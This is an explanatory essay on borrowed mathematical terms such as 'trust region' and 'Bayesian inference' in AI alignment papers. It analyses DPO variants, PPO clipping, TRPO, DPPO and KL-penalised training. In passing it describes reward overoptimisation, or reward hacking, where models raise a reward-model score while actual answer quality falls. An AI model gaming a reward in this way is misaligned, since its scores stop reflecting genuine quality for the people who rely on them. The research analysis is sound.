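# Borrowed Theoretical Vocabulary in AI Alignment Papers and Its Effect on Research Taste

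## What is borrowed theoretical vocabulary, and when is it a fault?

A borrowed term is a word with a precise meaning in one theory that researchers use to name a method or result outside that theory. Papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, contain many such terms, including "trust region" from numerical optimisation, "Bayesian" from probability theory and "causal" from the statistics of cause and effect. A borrowed term can specify exactly what a method guarantees, but it can also name a heuristic, a procedure that people keep because it works in practice, without a guarantee that covers its actual use.

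In optimisation, a trust region is the set of candidate solutions close enough to the current one for a local approximation to be reliable, and a trust-region algorithm confines each step to that set. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) gives the name "Trust Region" to a family of methods for training language models. The standard methods it builds on hold the model near a fixed earlier copy of itself. The new methods replace that copy with the current model every so many steps, or blend the current model into it at each step. Neither rule sets a maximum distance, as a trust region would. The paper explains the name in a parenthesis, saying that the approach "resembles Trust Region optimization methods". Its models get their better scores further away from the starting model.

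The method mostly works. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, rose from 18.2% to 27.7%. Some smaller tests went the other way, and one variant lost to its own baseline on a dialogue dataset, 35.0% to 40.6%. But these results don't affect whether the name fits. The trouble with the name is that the method has no radius. The moving copy is consistent with the name, since real trust-region algorithms also re-centre their region after each step.

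### How post-training works

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Later training, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves. At this stage, researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves from scores for its actions. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over the next token or over whole responses. If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the second token, given the first, a probability of 0.4, the two-token response has a probability of 0.2.

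Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate good example answers. They keep a frozen copy of the result, called the reference policy. They also train a second network, the reward model, to score answers based on people's choices between pairs of them. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this common arrangement. If four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the differences are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that the tokens of the best response become more likely and those of the last two less likely. The process then repeats with new responses.

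A reward model is only a rough stand-in for human judgement. If training pushes its score too far, the answers get worse even as the score goes up, a failure that researchers call reward overoptimisation. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where β is a number that the developer picks. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's, and average these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities as weights.

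KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If the reference policy answers "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(policy ‖ reference) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, while KL(reference ‖ policy) is about 0.51. The order matters most when a probability is near zero. If the policy never answered "no", KL(policy ‖ reference) would be only 0.69, but KL(reference ‖ policy) would be infinite. Gorbatovski and colleagues use the policy-first order in the training objective and the reference-first order in their account of overoptimisation. Total variation is a simpler measure, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. In the first example it is 0.4 in either order.

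Their work starts from offline methods, which need no new responses from the policy. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also needs no separate reward model. It trains on a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the reference policy as the baseline.

The penalty in the formula above measures how far the policy is from the reference policy, which normally stays fixed for the whole run. Trust-region theory instead limits how far one update moves the policy from the version that generated the latest batch of responses. Qi and colleagues write this formally as a constrained problem, maximising the estimated improvement while keeping the total variation between the old and new policies below a limit δ in every state (the prompt plus the tokens so far). One can limit KL(old ‖ new) instead, because a small KL divergence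 guarantees a small total variation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most widely used algorithm for the loop, replaces either limit with a rule that concerns only the sampled tokens.

### Four relations between a word and a method

A borrowed term can relate to a method in four ways: the theorem behind the term applies exactly, the theorem applies with a known error, the theory only suggested the method, or the term adds nothing to a plain description of the method.

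Multiplying token probabilities to get the probability of a response is an exact application of the chain rule of probability. The rule holds for every language model that generates one token at a time, however badly trained, so a reader who sees the name can rely on everything a textbook proves about it.

Qi and colleagues call the usual estimate of a policy update's effect a first-order approximation, an accurate name that indicates what the estimate leaves out. An algorithm has to judge how much reward a changed policy would earn using only responses from the old one. The estimate adds up the changes token by token and ignores how they combine. Suppose a two-token response earns a reward of 1 when both tokens are "yes" and 0 otherwise. The old policy says "yes" with probability 0.5 at each step, so it earns 0.25 on average. The new policy says it with probability 0.55 and earns 0.3025.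 Each probability has risen by 10%, so the estimated gain is 20%, or 0.05, while the true gain is 21%, or 0.0525. Qi and colleagues also bound the error, proving that the true gain is at least the estimate minus 2ξT(T − 1)D², where ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, T is the length of the response and D is the largest total variation between the two policies at any step. In the example, the subtracted term is 2 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 0.05² = 0.01, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.04. This term grows roughly with the square of the response's length, so a reader has to recalculate it for long responses.

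Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step, which makes the network less prone to memorising its data. The paper that introduced it compares this at length with sexual reproduction. Genetic theory only suggested the method, and can't be used to predict how a network with dropout will perform. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, nevertheless cite the paper as a good example because it confines the comparison to a section headed "Motivation".

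Many papers on neural networks use the borrowed term "deconvolution" for an operation called transposed convolution, and the term adds nothing useful. A convolution slides a small set of weights along a signal and, at each position, multiplies the values by the weights and adds up the results. A true deconvolution reverses this and recovers the signal, which a transposed convolution generally doesn't do. For example, with the weights (1, 1), convolving the signal (3, 1, 2) gives (4, 3). The transposed convolution of (4, 3) gives (4, 7, 3), which has the same length as the original signal but different values. "Transposed convolution" describes the operation completely, while "deconvolution" wrongly suggests that the convolution has been undone.

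Some papers are harder to classify. The paper that introduced Adam, an optimiser that became standard for training neural networks, includes a convergence theorem for convex problems, those whose objective has a single valley. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. By then Adam had already shown strong results in practice, and its success owed very little to the theorem.

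Borrowing a term becomes a fault when it leads readers to assume a closer relation to the original theory than exists. Like dropout, "Trust Region" DPO is a method suggested by a theory. A careful reader can learn this from the paper, which describes the relation as a resemblance to trust-region methods, but the name alone doesn't show it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls the method "a trust-region approach" without mentioning that this is a resemblance.

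### Earlier critics

The complaint is far older than language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what the program is supposed to demonstrate, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) reprints this passage and extends the complaint to the names of benchmarks, such as a "reading comprehension" test that led to headlines about computers that read better than people.

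McDermott proposed a one-minute check: replacing a suggestive name with a meaningless symbol and seeing whether the system still seems impressive. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, quotes the example of a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program stores only that happiness is a G1073. The work he criticized took its words from everyday psychology, but the check also works for terms borrowed from mathematics. Renaming the 2024 method "moving-reference DPO" removes nothing from the description except the expectation of a bounded step, which was never justified.

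McDermott's paper also criticized two other habits. Paine (2009), in a short appreciation also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, most enjoyed the account of a researcher who lists the shortcomings of version I of a program as though that were the same as having written version II, and so discourages anyone else from doing the work. McDermott admitted to having made all three mistakes himself, and expected other fields to have faults just as bad.

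In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, the economist Paul Romer (2015) coined "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols as theory does but leaves the links between them loose. His model of good practice is Robert Solow's use of "capital" in the 1950s. The word corresponded to a variable in the equations, to figures in the national accounts, and to machines and buildings that people could see. Romer contrasts this with a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, which adds an input called "location" to the production of goods. The word already had a precise meaning in economic geography, unrelated to the new equations. McGrattan and Prescott give their "location" no unit of measurement and assume that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether one more 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as one more 5-year-old.

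Romer also feared that mathiness would spread, for the same reason that sound cars disappear from the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one pay less for all of them, so owners of sound cars stop selling. Similarly, readers who have wasted enough time on loose mathematics will stop checking any mathematics, and careful authors will then have no reason to take care. Romer supports this argument about incentives with a few episodes from growth theory, where he was a party to the dispute. The charge is also easy to turn around, because economists who agree on the definition of mathiness can disagree about which papers fit it. *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, a reply on the site of the research organisation Equitable Growth, finds mathiness in a paper by Krusell and Smith on which Romer had relied.

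Lipton and Steinhardt brought the word "mathiness" into machine learning in 2018, as one of four patterns they saw in the field's papers. Another is speculation presented as explanation, and their best-known example is the original account of why batch normalisation, a technique for stabilising training, works. A third is the failure to find out where an improvement came from. They cite Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, who properly tuned the settings of a network design hardly changed since 1997 and beat a series of newer designs whose inventors had credited their gains to the architecture. The fourth is misuse of language, which they divide into three kinds.

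Suggestive definitions are new technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings, such as "thought vectors", or "fear" as the name of a technique. Overloaded terms already have a technical meaning and acquire a looser one. Besides "deconvolution", Lipton and Steinhardt point to fairness research, which took "disparate impact" from a complicated legal doctrine and used it for a simple equation. Suitcase words, Marvin Minsky's phrase, have several meanings, so two papers on "interpretability" may be about different things. Most borrowed terms in alignment research are overloaded. Because the original meaning of an overloaded term stays in use, readers can't tell from the word alone which meaning an author intends.

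Much of the evidence in the paper comes from Lipton and Steinhardt's own publications. Lipton coined the term "fear". Steinhardt admits that he included a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the algorithm but might give readers a sense of depth. He also admits that he wrote that high-dimensional data give attackers more room, though he had run no experiment on dimension. To spare students, they took the other examples from established researchers they admired. Because they chose the examples this way, the paper cannot show how common the patterns are. They only "speculate" that the patterns are on the rise, and they also label as speculation the causes they list, which are complacency after good results, a field that had grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers, and rewards for attention.

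Lipton and Steinhardt also report an objection from readers of their drafts, that research may get further if papers come out quickly, even if they are untidy. The 2012 paper that made neural networks dominant in image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Several of the techniques later turned out to be unnecessary, but few people would wish the paper had been delayed. Lipton and Steinhardt grant the point for exceptional results, but reply that in many cases the extra care takes only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing.

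### From a word to the next experiment

A more serious worry than untidiness is that loose language affects research taste, a researcher's judgement about which problems, explanations and experiments are worth pursuing. On this account, a word shapes a researcher's belief about why a method works, and that belief shapes their choice of the next experiment.

The 2024 method shows what the chain would look like. Someone who takes "trust region" at face value will believe that the gains come from keeping updates small, and will test different limits on their size. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that the gains come from restoring curvature in the loss. DPO's loss depends on how much more strongly the model prefers the good answer to the bad one than the reference policy does. As that gap widens, the loss surface flattens, with one factor in its curvature dropping from 0.25 at a gap of zero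 to about 0.007 at a gap of five. They hypothesise that once a run begins to lower the probability of good answers, the flatter surface makes the decline hard to reverse. Replacing the reference policy with the current model closes the gap and restores the curvature. A researcher who starts from this account would study when to reset the reference, or would vary β during training, which Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest as future work.

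Nothing here shows that any researcher went wrong in this way. The critics' advice assumes that a word can change what researchers believe, and that those beliefs can change which experiments they run. Lipton and Steinhardt urge authors to say which problems remain open, because researchers may neglect a question they wrongly presume to be resolved. McDermott's researcher who never writes version II does the same kind of harm. Neither paper measures that harm, and either link could be weak in practice. Specialists may read the equations and ignore the name, so that the word changes no beliefs. A laboratory may also choose its experiments based on its computing budget or what reviewers ask for, whatever its members think about the mechanism.

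## Does "trust region" describe what PPO and its successors do?

The term "trust region" is more justified for PPO than for the 2024 method, because PPO's inventors designed it as a less computationally demanding replacement for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which does limit each update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO. Whether PPO kept the trust region depends on what the theory behind TRPO requires of an update.

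### From an exact identity to a limit

Let μ be the policy that generated a batch of responses and π the policy after an update. The probability ratio r of a sampled token is π's probability of that token divided by μ's. Multiplying the ratios of all T tokens shows how much more likely π is than μ to write the whole response, so the change in average reward is exactly

J(π) − J(μ) = average over μ's responses of R × (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T − 1),

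where R is the reward of the response. This formula is hopeless for long responses because the product swings too wildly. If each of 4,096 tokens has a ratio of just 1.01, the product is about 5 × 10¹⁷.

A line of algebra splits the bracket into one term per token:

r₁ × … × r_T − 1 = sum over t of (r_t − 1) × r_{t+1} × … × r_T.

The surrogate objective, the first-order estimate from the first section, keeps the terms r_t − 1 and drops the later ratios. This is why it gave a gain of 20% instead of 21% in the earlier "yes" and "yes" example, where both ratios are 1.1. Qi and colleagues write the result as a performance-difference identity, in which the true change equals the surrogate minus an error term. Kakade and Langford proved the original version of this identity for reinforcement learning in general in 2002.

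The error can be bounded using the average size of each factor. The average size of r_t − 1 is twice the total variation between the policies at step t. The average size of the other factor, one minus the product of the later ratios, is twice the total variation between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response. This second total variation is at most (T − t)D, where D is the largest total variation at any step. Multiplying the two bounds by ξ, the largest possible reward, and summing over the response gives the term 2ξT(T − 1)D² from the first section. Because of the factor T − t, early changes can add the most to the bound, since they alter the context of everything that follows.

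Subtracting this term from the surrogate gives a lower bound on the true gain. The bound is zero when π equals μ, so any update that makes it positive is certain to raise the average reward. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* proves a bound of this kind and gives an algorithm that maximizes it at each step, so the expected reward never falls. But the algorithm named TRPO is a second one, which the paper calls "an approximation to Algorithm 1". It replaces the penalty term with a limit on KL divergence to allow larger updates.

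TRPO's theory limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies in every state, but implementations limit only its average over the states in the batch, and they approximate that average with a quadratic. The order of the arguments also varies between papers. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) writes the limit as KL(old ‖ new) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) writes it as KL(new ‖ old), though the two are nearly equal for very small steps.

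Both papers worked out how much of the guarantee still holds. If the average KL(old ‖ new) is at most δ, the average total variation is at most √(δ/2), so a δ of 0.02 allows 0.1. This limits how much worse a single update can make the policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* says that the choice of region had been "heuristically motivated" until then. A limit on losses is weaker than a guarantee of improvement, but TRPO has a region with a radius and a theorem with a known error, which is enough to justify its name.

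### What clipping limits

TRPO's steps are expensive, because each one requires information about the curvature of the problem. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) makes do with ordinary gradient steps on a modified objective. For each sampled token, PPO maximises

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

Here A is the advantage, which for language models is usually the response's score minus its group's average. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. With ε at its typical value of 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio rises above 1.2 if A is positive, or falls below 0.8 if A is negative. Clipping doesn't block updates that move the ratio back toward 1, so PPO can still reduce the probability of a token from a bad response after it has become more likely.

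The 2017 paper accurately describes this rule when it says that clipping "removes the incentive" for moving the ratio outside the interval. It also calls the clipped objective a lower bound, which is easy to confuse with TRPO's lower bound. TRPO's is a bound on the true gain, whereas PPO's is a bound on the surrogate, which can itself overstate the true gain.

Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio beyond the clipping range, but it doesn't limit how far the ratio can move. Each round begins with π equal to μ, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first gradient step. The length of that step depends on the slope of the objective and the optimiser's settings, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). Suppose a policy chooses between "yes" and "no" with probability 0.5 each, and its only parameter is the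 log-odds of "yes". If a sampled "yes" has an advantage of 1, one step with a learning rate of 4 moves the log-odds from 0 to 2 and the probability to 0.88, so the ratio is now 1.76. That learning rate is absurdly high, but clipping doesn't prevent the jump, and the gradient is zero afterwards, so it doesn't move the policy back. In a real network all tokens share the same parameters, so updates meant for other tokens can move this ratio even further from 1.

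The ratio is also a poor measure of distance. Total variation is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from μ, and PPO in effect estimates it from a single draw. Suppose a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 while the other tokens' probabilities fall in proportion. The total variation is 0.0099. On average, 9,999 draws out of 10,000 produce one of the other tokens, which gives an estimate of about 0.005, half the true value. The rare token gives an estimate of 49.5, although total variation cannot exceed 1.

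Qi and colleagues use the same rare token to show how this affects training. Its ratio is 100, so PPO clips the update if the advantage is positive, even though the token's probability has risen by only 0.0099. If a common token with a negative advantage drops from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808 and PPO does not clip the update, although the probability has changed by 0.19, about nineteen times as much. The upper limit of 1.2 has no effect on any token that starts above 0.833, because no probability can exceed 1.

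The interval also does not limit KL divergence. If μ says "yes" with probability 0.9 and π always says it, the ratio for a sampled "yes" is only 1.11, but KL(μ ‖ π) is infinite. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) lists PPO's failure to bound KL divergence as a known result, citing work from 2020.

*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) says that the clipped objective "does not" define a formal trust region, but that it will "abuse notation" and use the term anyway. It also gives the best theoretical defence of PPO, which is that clipping satisfies the conditions of mirror learning, a different framework with its own guarantees of improvement and convergence. Those guarantees assume that each round finds the exact maximum of its objective, whereas PPO takes a limited number of noisy gradient steps. The newest restatement, in *Generalized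 Proximal Policy Optimization* (October 2026), is close to that of Qi and colleagues. It describes clipping as a per-sample bound on a noisy proxy for the divergence.

### Tests on simulated robots

In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues tested whether PPO stayed within a trust region in practice. They trained small networks, with two layers of 64 units, to control the simulated bodies Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid. During the Humanoid runs, they recorded the largest probability ratio in each batch and the average KL divergence between successive policies.

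In Engstrom and colleagues' PPO runs, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the limit of 1 + ε that clipping is supposed to maintain, but the average KL divergence stayed low, in line with the limit of 0.07 they had set for TRPO. The runs therefore stayed within a trust region of the kind TRPO enforces, even though PPO's objective doesn't define one. This held for well-tuned settings, and they suspect that the optimiser accounts for much of it. In a stripped-down PPO with the same clipping rule, the divergence drifted upwards over the run, whereas in standard PPO it peaked halfway through and then fell.

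The stripped-down version lacked nine changes that the standard PPO code includes but the 2017 paper mentions only briefly or not at all. They include rescaling the rewards, initialising the weights differently and shrinking the learning rate over time. To separate the effect of the nine changes from that of the algorithm, the team compared five variants, training at least 80 agents for each estimate.

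| Variant | Update rule | Code-level changes | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | clipping | standard | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | clipping | none | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO-NoClip | no clipping | chosen by search | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| TRPO | KL limit | none | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | KL limit | chosen by search | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |

On Walker2d, switching between PPO and TRPO changed the reward by at most 242, while adding the code-level changes raised it by as much as 557. The corresponding figures were 99 and about 420 on Hopper, and 224 and 444 on Humanoid. (Engstrom and colleagues call these "average" improvements, but their formulas take the larger of two differences.) Most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, which people had credited to clipping, came from the code-level changes. The choice of algorithm still mattered on Humanoid, where TRPO with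 the code-level changes beat PPO by 1030 to 806, well outside the margins of error.

PPO without clipping scored 831 against PPO's 806 on Humanoid, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and 2867 against 3292 on Walker2d, where they don't. The comparison favored the version without clipping, because the team searched for its best combination of code-level changes on each task but gave PPO the standard set. Clipping is therefore unnecessary for a decent score, but the experiment doesn't show how much it adds when everything else stays the same.

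### The bound at 4,096 tokens

Long responses inflate the error term. Language models also have a problem that the simulated robots didn't, because developers usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. Rounding differences between the two programs produce slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, so some ratios differ from 1 before the first training step. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, a rounding error can even change which sub-networks are used.

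*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the classical bound for a response of 4,096 tokens with a very small KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. The bound limits the surrogate's error to 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001, or about 1,677. The reward lies between 0 and 1, so no update can change the average by more than 1. The bound is therefore vacuous, meaning true but too loose to exclude any possible outcome.

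They derive several tighter bounds and say that their method gives the "first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long responses. Their table doesn't support this. Its best bounds are 8.2 when only KL divergences are known and 4.1 when total variation is known too. The 4.1 improves on 1,677 by a factor of 409, but to certify an improvement, the surrogate would still have to predict a gain of more than 4.1 when the largest possible gain is 1. The second case also assumes a total variation of 0.05 between the two policies' distributions over whole responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, this alone means that the average reward can't change by more than 0.05. At these per-token and whole-response divergences, the formula behind the 4.1 drops below 1 only for responses of fewer than 1,000 tokens.

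Trust Region Masking discards a whole response if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues argue that masking single tokens, as PPO does, can't restore the guarantee, because setting a token's gradient to zero changes the loss but leaves the two policies as far apart as before. They acknowledge that the same objection applies to their own method. The guarantee requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the model could reach, so the bound doesn't apply if any response has to be discarded. They recommend monitoring the share of accepted responses as a test of this condition and aiming for more than 70%.

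An appendix gives a second guarantee that doesn't require the condition, but it subtracts the share of rejected responses from the predicted gain. At 70% acceptance, this lowers the guaranteed gain by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, before accounting for any other error.

Masking did keep training stable. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and found that PPO's clipping widened the gap between the two programs' probabilities and lowered the score on AIME 2025, a competition for school students. Both masking variants kept the gap small. But the variant that checks the largest divergence used a threshold of 0.05, which is 500 times the value in the table. At that threshold, the classical bound is about 839,000, and the better of the two KL-based formulas gives about 183 when using the table's figure for the whole response. The experiments therefore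 support masking as a heuristic but provide very little evidence about the guarantee.

### A rule based on total variation

Qi and colleagues changed the clipping rule to match the definition of a trust region. Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), keeps PPO's one-sided structure but blocks an update when an estimate of the divergence between the policies exceeds a threshold. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With a threshold of 0.15, DPPO reverses both outcomes in the earlier example, allowing the rare token's shift of 0.0099 and blocking the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. Most of their larger runs with total variation used a threshold of 0.2, which would also allow the second change, a fall of 0.19.

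The stability tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should reach nearly 100% on them. With methods that had no constraint, the mismatch between the two programs grew during training until performance collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. DPPO kept the mismatch low and came close to a perfect score.

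A second test concerned the anchor, the policy from which the algorithm measures distance. Many open-source implementations use the old policy's probabilities as recomputed by the training program. Qi and colleagues instead used the probabilities under which the generating program had sampled the tokens. When they switched a stable DPPO run to the recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else, the run collapsed. The theory predicts that the sampling probabilities are the right anchor, because μ in the bound is the policy that produced the data. Skipping the recomputation also reduces training compute by about 25%.

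They then looked for the updates that cause the unconstrained method to collapse. They blocked only those that had cut the probability of a token in a below-average response by 0.5 or more. This was enough to stabilise training, although such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not stabilise it.

The theory has little to do with this result. With D = 0.5, a maximum reward of 1 and responses of 8,000 tokens, about the longest the test allowed, the error term in Qi and colleagues' bound is 2 × 8,000 × 7,999 × 0.25, or about 32 million. DPPO's threshold of 0.15 gives 2.9 million. The term falls below 1 only if D is under 0.00009. Qi and colleagues also prove a second bound that grows more slowly with length, but its error term falls below 1 only if the total variation averages less than about 0.00003 per token. These figures are generous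 because they assume that the mask keeps every state within the threshold, whereas the minimal mask ignores above-average responses and does nothing about tokens that the model didn't sample.

The comparison of divergence estimates raises a similar doubt. A finer version of DPPO tracks the 20 most likely tokens, which held 99.4% of the probability at the start of one run and 99.9% after 100 steps. It performed about the same as the crude version, so Qi and colleagues conclude that the crude estimate is good enough. But the crude estimate, like PPO's ratio, uses only the sampled token. If that token's probability stays at 0.2 while another token loses 0.4 to a third, the estimate is zero and the true total variation is 0.4. The important change may therefore be that DPPO measures shifts in absolute rather than relative terms, regardless of how closely its estimate tracks the true divergence.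 Another of their experiments supports this explanation, since removing PPO's clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, without any divergence estimate, made training considerably faster.

DPPO beat GRPO, the version of PPO that scores each response against its group, in all five configurations of the larger tests. It also did better on ordinary preference training. A 4-billion-parameter model reached a length-corrected win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2 at step 150, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. By step 450 the reward model's score had risen from 51 to 70, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking, also called reward overoptimisation. A limit on each update can't replace the KL penalty here, because many small updates add up.

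### Was the term a mistake or a useful hint?

"Trust region" was the wrong term for clipping. Clipping does not limit the distance between policies, and its limit on the probability ratio fails in practice. Anyone who took the term literally would have expected PPO to prevent the fall from 0.99 to 0.80.

But the term also came with a definition. Qi and colleagues compared the clipping rule with that definition, worked out which tokens the rule would treat badly, and tested that prediction before building a better rule. The choice of anchor also follows from the theory. A vaguer label, such as "stable updates", would have given them nothing to check. Still, the theory wasn't the only way to find the problem. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that two earlier groups had noticed PPO clipping rare but important tokens, including words like "Wait" that often begin a correction, and had loosened or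 dropped the limit without deriving anything. On balance the term helped, but only because somebody went back to the mathematics almost nine years after the PPO paper. The guarantee didn't contribute to the improvement, since it is vacuous for both PPO and DPPO at these lengths.

Criticism of DPPO followed within months. In June, *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objected that DPPO applies the same threshold to every token. In the derivation of the bound, a change at one token affects all the tokens after it, so earlier changes affect more of the response. The paper also objected that a fixed threshold ignores how far the response has already drifted, and proposed a limit that tightens as the drift accumulates. In July, *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) pointed out that DPPO improves only the test of how far the policy has moved.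 DPPO still uses PPO's rule, which considers only the sampled token, to decide whether an update moves the policy further away.

The most revealing criticism came from Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, because four of its six authors had also worked on DPPO. They object that DPPO discards a token's gradient when the token's probability has moved too far, instead of using the gradient to bring the probability back. Their replacement, DRPO, multiplies each token's gradient by a weight that shrinks as the probability moves away from its old value, reaches zero at the threshold and turns negative beyond it. DRPO matched or beat the alternatives in all six settings they tested.

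Their results also weaken the earlier finding that a trust region is essential. Training without one did well in some settings, although accuracy dropped during the run in three of the six, in the worst case from 0.25 to 0.17. DPPO's best threshold was 0.15 for one model and 0.6 for the same model at lower numerical precision. The bound gives no reason for a threshold four times as large at lower precision. Perhaps rounding errors alone cause a tight threshold to block too many tokens in that case.

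Yao and colleagues report using a threshold of 12.5 for DRPO, but the formula compares it with a change in probability, which can't exceed 1. Unless their code uses a different scale, no token reaches the boundary, the weights stay between 0.92 and 1.08, and the corrective pull that is supposed to distinguish DRPO from DPPO never occurs.

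## Is training with a KL penalty Bayesian inference?

The borrowed term "Bayesian inference" fits training with the penalty β × KL(policy ‖ reference) much better than "trust region" fits clipping. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) correctly show that the optimum of the penalised objective has the form of a Bayesian posterior. Whether this result describes an actual training run depends on what the reward means and how the code computes the penalty. In GRPO, the group-scoring version of PPO, the penalty has the wrong gradient.

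### From a penalised reward to a posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probabilities someone assigns to the possibilities before seeing some evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each possibility. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior.

With π for the policy, ref for the reference policy and r(x) for the reward of a response x, the penalised objective is

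J(π) = average over π's responses of r(x) − β × KL(π ‖ ref).

The KL divergence is itself an average over π's responses, so the two terms combine into one:

J(π) = −β × average over π's responses of ln[π(x) / (ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β))].

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1 over all responses. Calling its sum Z and dividing by it gives a proper distribution,

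π*(x) = ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore π*, with the reference policy in the place of the prior and exp(r/β) in the place of the likelihood. (DPO starts from the same formula.)

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The reference policy gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The factors exp(r/β) are then 1 and 7.39, and multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.9 and 0.739. Dividing by the sum, 1.639, gives the second answer a probability of 0.45.

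Korbak and colleagues turn this resemblance into an actual use of Bayes' rule by introducing an event, "optimality", whose probability given a response x is exp(r(x)), with β absorbed into the reward. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. Subtracting a constant from every reward ensures this without changing the optimum. In the example, the rewards become −1 and 0 before dividing by β, and the event has a probability of exp(−2), or 0.135, given the first answer and 1 given the second. Bayes' rule then gives the second answer a probability of 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.135 + 0.1), which is again 45%.

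A neural network may not be able to represent π* exactly. Maximising J then finds the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*) among those the network can represent. Statisticians call this variational inference, which replaces a posterior that is too hard to compute with the closest member of a more manageable family.

### What the reading assumes

The first assumption is that the reward is a log-likelihood. Korbak and colleagues give an example where this is literally true, with a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is then the reference policy's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With the usual reward model, only the difference between two scores is meaningful, and it measures how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. The model's training doesn't determine the probability that a single answer is good.

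Pass-or-fail rewards, common in mathematics, fit Bayesian inference even less well. Conditioning on "the answer is correct" would remove every wrong answer and give the second answer in the example 100%, but the formula with β = 0.5 leaves the wrong answer at 55%. Korbak and colleagues cover strict requirements, such as never swearing, but they use a different target, which multiplies the reference policy by 0 or 1.

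The size of β has no Bayesian justification either. Dividing the reward by β raises the likelihood to the power 1/β, which amounts to counting the same evidence 1/β times, or twice when β is 0.5 and a thousand times when β is 0.001. Developers choose β by trial and error, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers "limited guidance" on such settings. They also mention an earlier finding, which their view doesn't explain, that the average reward during training rises roughly in line with the square root of KL(policy ‖ reference).

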